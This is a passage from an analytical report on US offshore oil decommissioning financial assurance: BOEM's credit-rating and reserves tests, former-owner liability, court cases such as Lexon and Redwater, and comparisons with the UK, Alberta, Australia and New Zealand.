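There is little evidence of how the new tests work in practice. Industry groups and several states sued to block the rule in June 2024, and the court paused the case in April 2025 so that the Interior Department could reconsider the rule. Liskow's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes to 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations* (2026) notes that BOEM never fully implemented it. BOEM had not required companies to provide the additional security when it proposed a replacement rule in March 2026. The proposal would restart the three-year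 phase-in from the date of the new rule.

### Where to set the credit rating

BOEM chose BBB− in 2024 because few companies with that rating default. From 1981 to 2020, an average of 0.24 percent defaulted within a year. Raising the requirement to BBB+ would have cut that rate only to 0.12 percent. BOEM also studied 276 companies and found that none that went bankrupt had been rated BBB− or better at the time or in the ten years before.

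In 2026, BOEM proposed to accept a credit rating of BB−, three steps below BBB−. Using data up to 2024, BOEM put the average one-year default rate at 0.21 percent for companies rated BBB− and 0.87 percent for those rated BB−. It called the difference an acceptable increase in risk.

Both annual rates are low, but the BB− rate is four times the BBB− rate, and companies hold leases for much longer than a year. If the risk stayed the same every year, 2.1 percent of BBB− companies and 8.4 percent of BB− companies would default within ten years.

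BOEM defends using one-year rates by saying that it normally reviews each company at least once a year and can demand security at any time. But this only works if the company can still provide the security after its rating falls. BOEM's earlier studies found two BB-rated companies that filed for bankruptcy within a year of losing that rating. Under the phase-in, a company that failed so quickly would have posted only the first third of its security. At BBB−, the bankruptcies BOEM studied suggest a warning of ten years or more.

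BOEM points out that both companies reorganized in bankruptcy and kept their decommissioning obligations. It expects other companies in the BB range to be strong enough to do the same. That may be right, since a company can default on its debts and keep operating its platforms, but two cases are not much evidence for a general rule.

One of BOEM's reasons for relaxing the requirements is the oil and gas market's "high volatility and depressed prices". These conditions make security more burdensome for companies, but they also make the government more likely to need it.

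The 2026 proposal would count a former owner's good credit rating as a reason to excuse the current owner from providing security. Not everyone in the oil industry wants this change. In its comment on the proposal, the American Petroleum Institute (API, 2026) called the current regulations "well-reasoned and workable". Its members own leases, but they have also sold leases to other companies and could have to pay for decommissioning if a buyer fails.

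Frequent changes make any threshold less useful for planning, because a company that buys a lease today cannot know which test it will face when it removes the platforms. The Interior Department issued new guidance on its financial tests in 1998, 2003, 2008 and 2016. It withdrew the 2016 guidance in 2020, proposed a different approach that same year, and adopted the present rule in 2024. Bracewell (2026) calls the latest proposal another "pendulum swing".

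### Whether to exempt strong companies at all

Some commenters on the 2024 rule wanted every company to post security, whatever its credit rating. BOEM answered that this would take money from companies unlikely to fail and do almost nothing to reduce the risk from other companies, because security for one lease cannot pay for decommissioning on an unrelated lease.

Another commenter warned that exempting strong companies would leave sureties with only risky customers. BOEM replied that sureties can adjust their premiums and collateral, and that a company no surety will take on is probably too risky. This is a reasonable defense of the price, but it doesn't help the government get security from the companies sureties reject, whose platforms need it most. BOEM's main threats against such a company are fines, a halt to production and cancellation of the lease, and the last two would stop the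 income that might have paid for decommissioning.

### What the reserves test measures

The reserves test is meant to show whether another company would take over the lease if its owner failed. A buyer takes on the cleanup along with the oil, so it will accept the lease only if the oil is worth clearly more than the cleanup will cost. BOEM says that in past bankruptcies, other companies acquired the leases whose reserves were worth at least three times the decommissioning cost.

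BOEM estimated that, under the 2024 rule, $9.67 billion of decommissioning liabilities would fail the rating test, but $2.66 billion of this would pass the reserves test and so be exempt from the security requirement.

The company must give BOEM the value of its reserves before subtracting any decommissioning cost, so that the calculation doesn't count the cost twice. It must discount future income from the reserves, but BOEM does not discount the cost of the cleanup. Industry commenters objected to comparing a discounted value with an undiscounted cost. At a discount rate of 10 percent, for example, a $140 million cleanup due in ten years has a present cost of only $54 million. BOEM answered that a default could bring the work forward. That is a good reason to use the full cost, and doing so gives a lease at three to one more of a cushion than the ratio suggests.

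The value must also come from the same lease as the liability. A company with a right-of-way for a pipeline cannot count the reserves in a nearby field, even if it owns them, because BOEM could not make it sell the field to pay for removing the pipeline. The 2026 proposal would let BOEM count those reserves if the company holds both the right-of-way and the field, although this would not by itself make the field available to pay for the removal.

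### What a price fall does

Suppose an unrated company owns a lease with 10 million barrels of proved reserves, which cost $35 a barrel to produce. Oil sells for $80 a barrel. Ignoring discounting and taxes, the reserves are worth $450 million. Decommissioning is estimated to cost $140 million at P70. The reserves are worth 3.2 times that, so the company posts no supplemental security.

The price then falls to $59, a drop of about a quarter. The profit on each barrel falls from $45 to $24, and the value of the reserves falls to $240 million. The ratio is 1.7, so BOEM can demand $140 million of security. The company would have to find about $47 million in the first 60 days with the phase-in, or the whole amount at once without it.

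The company would need this money when its credit line was probably shrinking too, because banks often limit an oil company's borrowing to a share of the value of its reserves. At the 8 percent premium that BOEM expects, a $140 million bond would cost $11.2 million a year, if a surety would issue one without requiring $140 million in collateral.

Even at $59 a barrel, the oil in this example is worth $100 million more than the cleanup, so another company might still buy the lease. BOEM's test works as intended by requiring security before that margin disappears. But the requirement takes effect all at once. If the value of the reserves falls from $421 million to $419 million, the security required rises from nothing to $140 million. A company just above the line therefore has good reason to dispute a small change in value.

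BOEM believes that a lease at three to one would most likely stay viable through a price collapse like the one from late 2014 to early 2016, when oil lost roughly two-thirds of its value. This seems doubtful for fields with high production costs. A similar fall from $80 would take the price to about $27, which is less than the company in the example spends to produce each barrel, so its reserves would be worth nothing until the price recovered.

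BOEM's proposal to use P50 instead of P70 would also affect this test, delaying and reducing the security required. If the P50 estimate for the lease were $110 million, the company would pass until its reserves fell to $330 million, and would then have to provide $110 million in security.

### Security agreements in the North Sea

In the UK, oil companies have built a similar test into private contracts. British law can make any one owner of an offshore installation pay for all of its decommissioning, and the government can sometimes pursue former owners as well, so each owner has a reason to make sure the others can pay. They often do this through a decommissioning security agreement. The trade association Offshore Energies UK (formerly Oil & Gas UK) has published a model agreement.

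Under a typical agreement, the operator estimates two figures every year. The net value is what the field is still expected to earn after operating costs. The net cost is what decommissioning will take. The owners multiply the net cost by a risk factor that they have negotiated, such as 1.5, to allow for overruns and mistakes in the forecast. They start providing security when the net value is no longer greater than the result. The total they must provide is then

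(net cost × risk factor) − net value

and each owner provides its share. With a risk factor of 1.5, the requirement for a $140 million job would compare with BOEM's as follows:

| Value of the remaining oil | Security under BOEM's 2024 rule | Security under the UK formula |
|---|---|---|
| $450 million | None | None |
| $240 million | $140 million | None |
| $150 million | $140 million | $60 million |
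| $70 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| Nothing | $140 million | $210 million |

The UK formula requires security later but increases it gradually, so a small change in value causes only a small change in security. By the end, the owners have provided security worth 150% of the expected cost. The weakness is in the middle of the table. If the price suddenly collapses when the field is worth $150 million, the owners have only $60 million of security for a $140 million decommissioning job.

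An independent trustee normally holds the security, which may be cash, letters of credit from banks with high enough ratings, or other promises the owners have agreed to accept. If a bank won't renew its letter of credit and the owner has no replacement, the trustee can draw the money and hold it as cash. Since 2008, British law has protected money set aside this way from an insolvent owner's other creditors, which is an advantage over a parent's unsecured guarantee.

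Tax relief reduces the amount of security UK owners need to provide. Companies can claim relief on decommissioning, and since 2013 the government has signed contracts guaranteeing them a set level of it, so owners can base their security on the cost after tax. If relief covers 40 percent of a $140 million job, they need to secure only $84 million before applying the risk factor, and the taxpayer in effect guarantees the other $56 million.

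If the operator overstates the field's value to delay having to post security, an owner that might have to pay another owner's share of the decommissioning costs can object, and an independent expert settles the dispute. But the current owners may all prefer to keep their cash for another year. Former owners are more reliable critics because they earn nothing from the field and can only lose from a delay, so it helps to include them in the agreement.

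### Alberta's ratio and the Redwater case

For nearly two decades, the regulator in the Canadian province of Alberta calculated a monthly ratio for each company, dividing the "deemed assets" of all its wells by their "deemed liabilities". If the ratio fell below one, the company had to pay a deposit equal to the difference between the liabilities and the assets.

The regulator calculated deemed assets by multiplying a company's oil and gas production over the past year by the industry's average profit per unit, and then by three years. It calculated deemed liabilities from standard costs for plugging wells and restoring the land. The method was easy to apply to hundreds of companies, and no company could inflate its result with an optimistic forecast.

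But the formula used the industry's average profit per barrel instead of the company's own. Suppose a company produces 100,000 barrels a year and the industry average is C$25 a barrel. Its deemed assets are three years of production at that average, or C$7.5 million. If its deemed liabilities are C$6 million, the ratio is 1.25 and it posts no security. But if its wells are old and costly to run, and it earns only C$5 a barrel, three years of production will earn it C$1.5 million. The average also covered several years, so it was slow to reflect a fall in prices.

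The deposit was small even when the formula required one. If the same company's production fell by 40 percent, its deemed assets would be C$4.5 million and its deposit C$1.5 million, a quarter of the cleanup cost. The other three-quarters would depend on assets that might be worthless.

The ratio gave little warning that Redwater Energy, a small Alberta producer, would fail. Redwater went into receivership in 2015, owing its main lender about C$5 million. It had 127 wells, pipelines and other facilities, and most of its wells were spent. It had never paid a deposit, because its ratio did not fall below one until after the receivership began, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton* (2019).

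The receiver wanted to sell the few good wells for the lender's benefit and abandon the rest. Two lower courts allowed this, holding that federal bankruptcy law overrode the province's cleanup orders. After the first ruling, in 2016, the regulator began requiring companies buying wells to have a ratio of at least two, to avoid more cases like Redwater.

The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by five votes to two. It held that the regulator was enforcing a public duty, not collecting a debt as a creditor, so the estate had to use its assets for the cleanup before paying the lender. The ruling gives lenders a strong reason to check a company's old wells before lending to it. If the good wells sell for less than the cleanup costs, the ruling cannot make up the shortfall, and the Orphan Well Association, an industry-funded body, must deal with the remaining cleanup.

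In December 2021, Alberta began replacing the ratio with a broader assessment. The regulator now considers a company's finances, the size of its liabilities, the remaining life of its reserves, how it runs its sites and how much cleanup it is doing. It also sets a minimum that companies must spend on cleanup each year, which totaled C$422 million across the industry in 2022 and C$700 million in 2023.

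The new assessment uses much better information about each company, but it relies more on the regulator's judgment, so companies and their lenders cannot calculate the result as easily. The spending requirement may be the more important change, because it reduces the liability every year even if the asset valuations are wrong.

### How much warning a test gives

A higher trigger gives more warning. Suppose that the value of a field falls by 20 percent a year as the oil runs out, and that everyone values it correctly:

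| Test | Who values the assets | Trigger | Time until the assets are worth only the cleanup cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOEM, 2024 | The company, in an audited reserve report | 3 times the cost | 4.9 years |
| UK agreement with a risk factor of 1.5 | The operator, with an independent expert for disputes | 1.5 times the cost | 1.8 years |
| Alberta's old ratio | The regulator, by formula | Equal to the cost | None |

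BOEM's phase-in would take three of its 4.9 years. When the company posted the last third of the security, the lease would be worth about 1.5 times the cleanup cost. That is enough time if the decline is steady. But if a price fall suddenly halved the value of a lease just above BOEM's trigger, the lease would be worth only 1.5 times the cleanup cost before the phase-in began. The same fall would leave the oil in a UK field just above its trigger worth only three-quarters of the cleanup cost, before the owners had provided any security.

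The way companies value reserves can take up more of this time. BOEM accepts the method that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires for financial reports, which averages the oil prices on the first day of each of the previous twelve months. If the price in the earlier example fell from $80 to $59 in mid-November, only the December price would reflect the drop. The average would be $78.25, so the year-end report would value the reserves at about $433 million. The lease would still pass at 3.1 to 1, although its ratio at the current price would be 1.7 to 1.

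BOEM does not have to wait for a company's next annual report, because it also follows rating changes, quarterly accounts and the news. But the regulation does not require it to review companies on a fixed schedule. Several commenters asked BOEM to write a yearly review into the rule, and it declined because it already does one in practice. A proxy rating can also be based on accounts for a year that ended as much as twelve months earlier.

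Valuing the reserves every month at the current price would detect a fall sooner. It would also make companies buy bonds during brief dips and cancel them soon after. With a single trigger, each dip could lead to a demand for the full amount. Frequent valuation is easier to combine with a formula like the UK's, under which a temporary fall in value leads to a smaller demand.

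## The liability of prior owners

If a company fails before any test has required it to post security, the government can make the lease's earlier owners do the decommissioning, whatever it costs. The government pays nothing for this protection, but some of those owners may have sold the lease decades ago and had no control over it since.

### Who owes what

In the United States, a seller stays liable for the wells, platforms and pipelines that existed when it sold the lease, but not for later additions. The buyer becomes liable for both.

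Suppose Company A installs a platform and drills four wells, then sells the lease to Company B. B adds two wells and a pipeline and sells to Company C, which drills three more wells and goes bankrupt:

| Facilities | Cost of decommissioning | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| A's platform and four wells | $24 million | A, B and C |
| B's two wells and pipeline | $6 million | B and C |
| C's three wells | $3 million | C only |

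The government can order B to do $30 million of this work, although the equipment B installed accounts for only $6 million of it. If B has failed too, A must do $24 million of the work, and the other $9 million becomes an orphaned liability, a cleanup obligation for which no solvent current or former owner is responsible. Taxpayers must then pay for it unless B or C posted security.

A is liable for the decommissioning work itself, so its liability can grow after the sale. The blog post *Decommissioning certainty how so* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2023) points out that an early owner may have to decommission old facilities regardless of later damage, modifications or neglected maintenance. If a hurricane toppled the platform and raised the removal cost from $20 million to $200 million, A could owe the full $200 million for a platform it had not controlled for twenty years.

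Sellers try to protect themselves by making the buyer promise to do the decommissioning and to repay them if they have to do it instead. This promise does not bind the government. It is also worth little when the seller needs it, because the government usually turns to former owners after the buyer has run out of money.

### How BSEE orders former owners to act

In 2020 the Interior Department proposed that BSEE call on the most recent former owner first and then work backward. BSEE dropped this from its final rule in 2023, so it can start with any former owner that is liable for the facility.

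In the example, BSEE could order A to remove the platform even if B were solvent. This seems unfair to A, which may have picked a reliable buyer and still have to pay for B's decision to sell to C. Requiring BSEE to start with B would also give sellers a stronger reason to examine their buyers. But BSEE could then be left arguing with a reluctant B while the wells deteriorated, even though A had the money and equipment to start the work.

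BSEE (2023) also gave former owners more time than it had first proposed, after several commenters called the deadlines too short. Liskow lists the final ones:

| What the former owners must do | Proposed deadline | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Start maintaining and monitoring the facilities | 30 days | 30 days |
| Choose one operator or agent for the decommissioning | 60 days | 90 days |
| Submit a decommissioning plan | 90 days | 150 days |

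BSEE can lengthen or shorten these periods in unusual circumstances. The first deadline is short because an abandoned platform still needs working navigation lights and someone to check for leaks. The second may be the hardest to meet, since companies that have not dealt with each other for years must agree on who will run the job.

Under BSEE's *30 C.F.R. § 250.1708* (2023), a former owner that fails to maintain the facilities or submit a decommissioning plan may face civil penalties and lose its right to operate offshore. Losing that right could cost a company that still produces oil in the Gulf far more than the cleanup, but the threat is weaker against a company that has left.

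An order to one former owner does not release the current owner or any other former owner. If one of them appeals, BSEE can still pursue the rest, so a company cannot stop the work for everyone by challenging its own order.

The rule does not settle how former owners should divide the cost among themselves. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023), the rule is neutral about their contracts and does not address whether a company that pays can recover from the others. The companies have to work this out by agreement or in court.

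Liskow describes one such case, between two companies with past interests in a lease operated by ATP, the oil company that went bankrupt in 2012. When Sojitz gave its interest back, it paid ATP its estimated share of the decommissioning costs. BSEE later required Sojitz to do the work anyway. The other company, UNOCAL, had paid nothing toward decommissioning, although it had received royalties throughout the lease's productive life. The trial judge ordered UNOCAL to bear the entire cost so that Sojitz would not pay twice. UNOCAL appealed, arguing that BSEE had no claim for money damages that Sojitz could take over.

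### Fieldwood and Apache

Fieldwood Energy's bankruptcy was the largest ever in the American offshore oil industry. In 2013 Fieldwood paid Apache $3.75 billion for its properties in the shallow Gulf and agreed to decommission them. Apache knew that the government could still hold it responsible for that work, so it required security from Fieldwood. Fieldwood provided letters of credit and set up trusts that would receive a share of the properties' profits.

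Fieldwood first went bankrupt in 2018. In the reorganization, Apache agreed to accept surety bonds in place of some letters of credit. Fieldwood emerged with less debt but filed for bankruptcy again in August 2020, after oil prices collapsed. By the government's count, it then had over $7 billion of decommissioning liability across hundreds of wells and platforms.

In June 2021, the court approved a plan that divided the properties into three groups. Fieldwood's lenders took over many of the most valuable ones through a new company, which also assumed the cost of decommissioning them. The old Apache properties went to a separate company, later called GOM Shelf, which was to spend its income from the remaining oil and gas on running and decommissioning them. Fieldwood abandoned other properties, and BSEE ordered their former owners to maintain and decommission them.

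In a joint comment to BOEM, the Gulf Energy Alliance, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and five other groups say that none of the $7 billion fell on taxpayers. These groups have an interest in making this claim, since independent oil producers would benefit if BOEM relied more on former owners. If they are right, the system protected taxpayers in the hardest case it has faced. It worked because most of the properties had once belonged to large companies that were still solvent.

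Apache fared much worse. In 2022 GOM Shelf told BSEE that it could not pay for some of the decommissioning due, and BSEE ordered Apache and other owners to do the work. In its 2021 accounts, Apache had already estimated its share at about $1.2 billion and expected to recover only $740 million from its security. It recorded a loss of $446 million on properties it had sold eight years earlier.

Apache also had trouble collecting the security. In June 2023 four sureties sued to stop it from drawing on the bonds and letters of credit, claiming they no longer had to pay. Two had issued bonds directly to Apache, and the other two had backed the bank that issued the letters of credit. A Texas judge refused to block Apache while the case continued.

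Apache then drew the full amount of the letters of credit, but the sureties refused to pay on the bonds. So Apache had given up some of its most dependable security when it accepted bonds in 2018.

Another group of insurers had issued bonds for Fieldwood and wanted to keep their subrogation rights after the sale of its assets. Subrogation lets someone who pays another party's debt take over the creditor's claims. Park (2024) reports in *5th Circ. Affirms Subrogation Loss In Fieldwood Energy Sale* that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against them.

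### Whether a surety can recover from former owners

The Fifth Circuit considered subrogation again in a dispute over West Cameron Block 168, a lease off Louisiana. The surety was Lexon, which had lost its collateral when the bank behind Linder Oil's letters of credit closed. Lexon Insurance's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for the Supreme Court to hear the case, traces the lease's history:

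| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1983 | A company that later became part of BP leases the block and drills the first well |
| 1988 | Chevron acquires the lease, and goes on to drill more wells and install pipelines |
| 2005 | Chevron sells to Linder Oil |
| 2006 | Sojitz buys a half share |
| 2015 | Sojitz sells its share back |
| 2016 | Lexon issues $11.16 million of bonds for Linder |
| 2017 | Linder files for bankruptcy |
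| 2021 | Lexon pays the government the full amount of the bonds |

The government gave Lexon's $11.16 million to Sojitz, which completed the decommissioning for $13.64 million. The bonds covered 82 percent of the cost, leaving about $2.5 million for the former owners to pay. Lexon sued BP, Chevron and Sojitz to get its money back. It argued that because the government could have ordered any of them to decommission facilities on the lease, a surety that had paid the government should be able to make them pay.

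The court rejected Lexon's claims against BP, Chevron and Sojitz in August 2025. In *Lexon Insurance Company v. Chevron U.S.A*, Judge Ramirez (2025) first considered a federal statute on the rights of sureties. The statute gives a surety that has paid the government the same priority as the government when it claims against the insolvent company, and lets the surety sue "under the bond". But the three companies were not parties to the bonds, so Lexon could not use the statute against them.

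Lexon also relied on equitable subrogation, a rule that federal judges have developed over more than a century to let sureties recover what they have paid. Ramirez held that this rule did not apply, because Congress requires courts to fill gaps in federal law offshore with the law of the nearest state. No federal statute covered a surety's claim against former owners, so the court applied Louisiana law.

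Louisiana allows subrogation only in the situations listed in its civil code. A party that pays a debt it owes with others, or for them, can take over the creditor's rights if it "has recourse against the others as a result of the payment". The trial court found that Lexon had no such recourse, and Lexon did not challenge this finding on appeal. It argued that another article of the code gave it broader rights, but the appeals court disagreed.

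Two other claims failed because of Linder's contracts. Lexon argued that the former owners were fellow sureties and should share the cost. Ramirez found no evidence that they were sureties, and noted that Linder had promised to bear the whole cost and protect them from it. Lexon also claimed that its payment had unfairly enriched the former owners. The court answered that the benefit was legitimate because it came from a promise they had bargained for when they sold their interests.

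The magistrate judge who first considered the case reasoned more practically that the former owners had to act only if Linder defaulted, and Lexon had issued its bonds to cover that default. Lexon therefore had to pay first, and the former owners were in effect a backup for the surety. A bankruptcy judge had reached the same result in the Tri-Union case in 2012.

Lexon asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the federal rule on subrogation applies offshore. Lexon argued that if it does, there is no gap for state law to fill. The Court declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026 (Goldberg, 2026, *Justices Won't Disturb BP, Chevron Win In Well Cleanup Fight*). The denial leaves the Fifth Circuit's ruling in place where most offshore disputes arise, though it does not mean that the justices agreed with it. Because the ruling depends on Louisiana law, a surety might still have a better chance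 off the coast of another state.

Two people connected with Linder signed an indemnity agreement, and Lexon has claims against them. The trial court found them liable but had not decided how much they owed when Lexon filed its petition. This helps explain why sureties want personal guarantees and collateral. Off Louisiana, at least, a surety cannot count on a wealthy former owner to reduce its losses, so it has reason to charge more or demand better collateral.

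### Should a strong former owner replace security?

BOEM's 2026 proposal would excuse a current owner from providing supplemental security if a liable former owner has a credit rating of at least BB−, or an equivalent rating calculated by BOEM. BOEM could still demand security for anything the former owner doesn't have to decommission. In the three-company example, if only B had a good enough rating, C might have to provide security for its own $3 million of wells but not for the other $30 million. If only A had such a rating, C might have to provide security for $9 million.

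BOEM argues that when a solvent former owner can do the work, security adds little protection for taxpayers and mainly protects the former owner. West Cameron 168 supports this. Even without Lexon's bonds, the government could have ordered Chevron and Sojitz to decommission their facilities. The bonds reduced what the former owners paid from as much as $13.6 million to $2.5 million.

The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, adds in its comment to BOEM that buyers would otherwise pay for security twice. The buyer and seller of a lease already negotiate the price and the security. One small producer had bought $1 billion to $1.5 billion of bonds to protect sellers and feared having to buy a second set for the government. The office also argues that security from the buyer weakens the seller's incentive to check whether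 the buyer is financially sound.

The independent producers' groups make the same point in terms of fairness. Suppose a seller could get $50 million for a lease without security, or $40 million if the buyer also provided a $24 million bond. A seller that chooses $50 million accepts the risk in return for an extra $10 million. If BOEM later makes the buyer post a bond, the seller keeps the extra money and no longer bears most of the risk.

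The American Petroleum Institute (API), Shell and Chevron oppose the waiver. API objects that the waiver would shift the burden of financial assurance to former owners, which no longer have a contract with BOEM or control operations on the leases. Bud's Offshore Energy, which also opposes the waiver, quotes API's comments and reports that Chevron estimates its potential liability for defaulting owners at about $2 billion.

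API says many sellers relied on BOEM's power to demand security from their buyers. Without that security, a current owner could set aside little for decommissioning, file for bankruptcy when production ended, and leave the work to others. API also says that sellers became jointly and severally liable only under rules issued in 1997, and that the proposal would apply even to companies that sold before then. It doubts that BOEM could get enough financial information from former owners, which may no longer have any dealings with the agency.

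#### Does the waiver save money or move the cost?

BSEE can already order former owners to decommission what they left behind, so API overstates its case when it calls the waiver a new liability. But the waiver would remove the bond money that now goes toward decommissioning before former owners have to pay. If BOEM had waived Linder's bonds because Chevron was creditworthy, the former owners could have paid over five times as much.

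In its economic analysis, BOEM describes the change as a transfer from current to former owners. The independent producers reject that description because they say buyers already compensated sellers through higher prices. Whether they did depends on what each seller expected at the time of the sale. A seller that expected BOEM to require a bond from the buyer had less reason to charge more for bearing the risk.

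The date of the sale therefore matters. If API is right about 1997, companies that sold earlier could hardly have charged for a liability that did not yet exist. The evidence conflicts for sales between 1997 and 2014. BOEM believes major companies began regularly protecting themselves only in 2014, while the independent producers say earlier sellers took higher prices instead. The Office of Advocacy's evidence does not settle the question, because it comes from small companies that want the waiver.

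The argument for a waiver is strongest for future sales. A seller that knows BOEM will not require a bond can demand one itself, lower the price or look for a stronger buyer. API predicts that sellers will ask for a lot of security, which would reduce the savings BOEM expects. But these sellers would have a choice, unlike a company that sold in 1995. BOEM could avoid much of API's objection by applying the waiver only to leases transferred after the rule takes effect.

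Another, cheaper solution to the complaint about paying twice is a dual-obligee bond, which can protect both the seller and the government for a single premium. If a buyer's existing bond names only the seller, the seller and the surety would have to agree to change it, which BOEM could encourage. Unlike the waiver, a dual-obligee bond would leave money in place if the former owner failed.

#### How safe is the replacement?

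The past record supports BOEM's position. The independent producers' groups say that offshore companies that have gone bankrupt since 2009 had $17 billion in decommissioning liabilities, and that the government's losses were less than 1 percent of that amount. All of those losses came from properties with no former owner to call on. In one case that is still open, ConocoPhillips, Devon and Occidental are contesting a 2020 BSEE order to pay for decommissioning a Signal Hill lease off California.

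Under the proposal, BOEM would accept a former owner rated BB−, which is below investment grade. The groups argue that former owners are reliable because Exxon, BP, Shell and Chevron are worth an average of $346 billion, but financially weaker companies would also qualify.

The default rates that BOEM uses show how much this matters. For a current owner rated B− and a former owner rated BB−, the one-year rates are 8.73 and 0.87 percent. If these risks were independent and stayed constant, the chance that both companies would default within ten years would be

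(1 − 0.9127¹⁰) × (1 − 0.9913¹⁰) = 60% × 8.4% = 5.0%

For a single company rated BBB−, the minimum that BOEM now requires, the chance would be 2.1 percent. The pair is therefore more than twice as likely to leave the government without a solvent owner. The true difference is probably larger, because a long fall in oil prices would hurt both companies. A default also does not always end in abandonment, so these figures are best used to compare the two rules.

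BOEM could demand security from the current owner when the former owner's rating fell. But a company rated B− already has trouble getting a bond, and a surety would know that BOEM was asking because the former owner's credit had weakened. A higher minimum rating for former owners would remove much of this risk and still exempt most leases that once belonged to a major oil company from the security requirement.

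The waiver also gives the current owner less reason to maintain its platforms or plug its wells early, since it has posted no security and may expect someone else to do the decommissioning. The former owner would benefit from this work but cannot order it unless it kept that right when it sold. The Office of Advocacy is right that sellers should choose their buyers carefully, but they can do so only before the sale, and the buyer may later sell the lease to someone else.

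### Britain, Australia and New Zealand

Other countries also pursue former owners, but give them more protection than the United States does. Under Britain's Petroleum Act 1998, the government serves notices that make the owners of an offshore installation responsible for submitting a decommissioning program and carrying it out. The government can withdraw a company's notice after the company sells its share, but can make the company responsible again if the remaining owners fail to do the work.

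The British government treats this power as a last resort and must give a former owner a chance to respond before using it. The risk is still one reason sellers insist on the security agreements common in the North Sea. Under these agreements, money held by a trustee is used before the former owner's, much as Lexon's bonds protected Chevron.

Australia could not hold the former owner responsible in its most expensive decommissioning failure. Woodside, Australia's largest oil and gas company, sold the Northern Endeavour, a floating production vessel in the Timor Sea, to a small company called Northern Oil & Gas Australia. The safety regulator stopped production in 2019 because of corrosion, and the new owner collapsed soon afterward because the vessel was its only source of income. Woodside had no legal duty to take the vessel back, so the government took over the decommissioning.

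The government decided to recover the cost from the whole offshore industry through a levy of 48 Australian cents on each barrel of oil equivalent. The levy spared taxpayers, but a company producing 10 million barrels a year would pay A$4.8 million even if it had been careful and had no part in the sale of the Northern Endeavour.

In 2021 Australia changed the law so that the government could order former owners to clean up. It can also pursue related companies, and others that profited substantially from the project or could influence how the owner ran it. This goes further than the American rule because it makes it harder for a parent company to escape liability by holding the lease through a subsidiary with few assets. But the law covers only former owners that gave up their interests since the beginning of 2021, so it largely avoids API's objection about old sales. It does not cover Woodside's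 sale of the Northern Endeavour, which happened before then.

New Zealand had a similar failure in 2019, when Tamarind Taranaki went into liquidation and left the government to decommission the Tui oil field. A 2021 law made companies that sold their permits liable if a later owner could not pay. In 2025, Parliament reopened the country to new offshore exploration and softened this rule by letting ministers decide which former owners to pursue.

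This discretion lets ministers avoid ordering a company to pay for damage that it did little to cause. It may also attract investors who feared a permanent liability. But sellers can no longer know whether a future minister will make them pay, so it is harder for them to decide how much security to demand from buyers. Politically influential companies also get a chance to argue that someone else should do the work.

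## How much of the offshore cost has been secured

The Interior Department has collected security for less than a tenth of the likely cost of offshore decommissioning because it relies on current and former owners to do the work. Companies that can pay are responsible for most of the rest, so the unsecured amount is a poor guide to what taxpayers will lose.

### Less than a tenth

In December 2015, GAO reported that decommissioning in the Gulf would cost $38.2 billion. Interior held or required about $2.9 billion in bonds and other security, or 7.6 percent of the total, according to Reuters Events' *Intelligence brief*. Waivers explain most of the gap. Petroleum News reported that BOEM had reviewed the finances of 47 companies and excused them from providing supplemental bonds for another $33 billion.

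The $38.2 billion figure was uncertain. Interior's main data system calculated some estimates wrongly, and officials had to replace them by hand. New regulations that month required companies to report most, but not all, of their decommissioning costs to Interior. Errors matter most in deep water, where officials expected plugging a single subsea well to cost at least $21 million, 140 times their estimate for a well on a fixed platform in shallow water.

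Little had changed eight years later. According to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024), BOEM held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds in June 2023, when estimates of the total decommissioning cost ranged from $40 billion to $70 billion. The bonds covered 5 to 9 percent of that cost, leaving at least $36.5 billion uncovered. Under BOEM's more recent estimate of $35 billion to $41 billion, the same bonds would cover 8.5 to 10 percent.

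GAO calls the unsecured amount a financial risk to the federal government. But the government would have to pay all of it only if every company liable for the unsecured work failed, including the largest oil companies in the world.

### Missed deadlines

Low security is a bigger problem if the regulator can't get companies to do the work on time. For Gulf leases that ended between 2010 and 2022, companies missed the one-year deadline for about 4,700 of 10,600 wells and 1,300 of 2,300 platforms. By June 2023, more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue. About 1,700 of the overdue wells were on expired leases, and companies had left more than 700 of those without even a temporary plug.

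BSEE had sent citations or orders for about 94 percent of the overdue wells on expired leases, but it had open civil penalty cases for only 32 of them, less than 2 percent. It had never suspended a company's operations for failing to decommission, and it had asked BOEM only once to consider disqualifying a company partly for that reason.

BSEE officials told GAO they were reluctant to impose fines because a fine could push a weak company into bankruptcy. If a company has $10 million left and needs $12 million to remove a platform, a $1 million fine would increase the shortfall from $2 million to $3 million, and the money would go to the Treasury instead of the removal. Suspending operations would cut off the company's income. The threat of punishment is therefore weakest against the companies most likely to default, unless someone else is also liable for the work.

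Companies can also stall. Officials said some had proposed new uses for old platforms and then never submitted the plans. A company can also appeal a fine to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, which had 460 pending cases at the end of fiscal year 2022.

BSEE set its deadlines for idle wells on active leases in guidance instead of regulations, and officials doubted they could enforce those deadlines. More than 800 of the overdue idle wells in the Gulf had produced nothing for over ten years. Off California, companies had not removed any of the eight platforms on expired leases. BSEE does not think one year is a realistic deadline there, because the platforms are very large and the region lacks the equipment to remove them.

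More security would not solve all of these problems. BSEE began trying to hire contractors for orphaned wells and platforms in 2020, but struggled even when Congress had provided the money. When GAO reported in January 2024, BSEE had only recently arranged a contract for inspections, safety work and plugging.

### Three decades of changing rules

The present system dates from 1997, when BOEM's predecessor, the Minerals Management Service, set base bonds and gave itself the power to demand more from financially weak companies. Since then, the government has repeatedly changed how it uses that power:

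| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | Regulations list five criteria for demanding supplemental security, without weights |
| 1998 to 2008 | Three successive notices explain how the agency will apply the criteria |
| September 2016 | BOEM issues a new notice after GAO's criticism |
| February 2020 | BOEM rescinds the 2016 notice |
| October 2020 | Interior proposes to use credit ratings and reserves, and to waive security if a former owner is financially strong |
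| June 2023 | Interior makes a new proposal without the waiver for former owners |
| April 2024 | Interior adopts the 2023 approach and expects it to require $6.9 billion in new security |
| June 2024 | Industry associations and several states sue in Louisiana |
| April 2025 | The court pauses the case at the request of both sides |
| March 2026 | Interior proposes to bring back the waiver and relax two other requirements |

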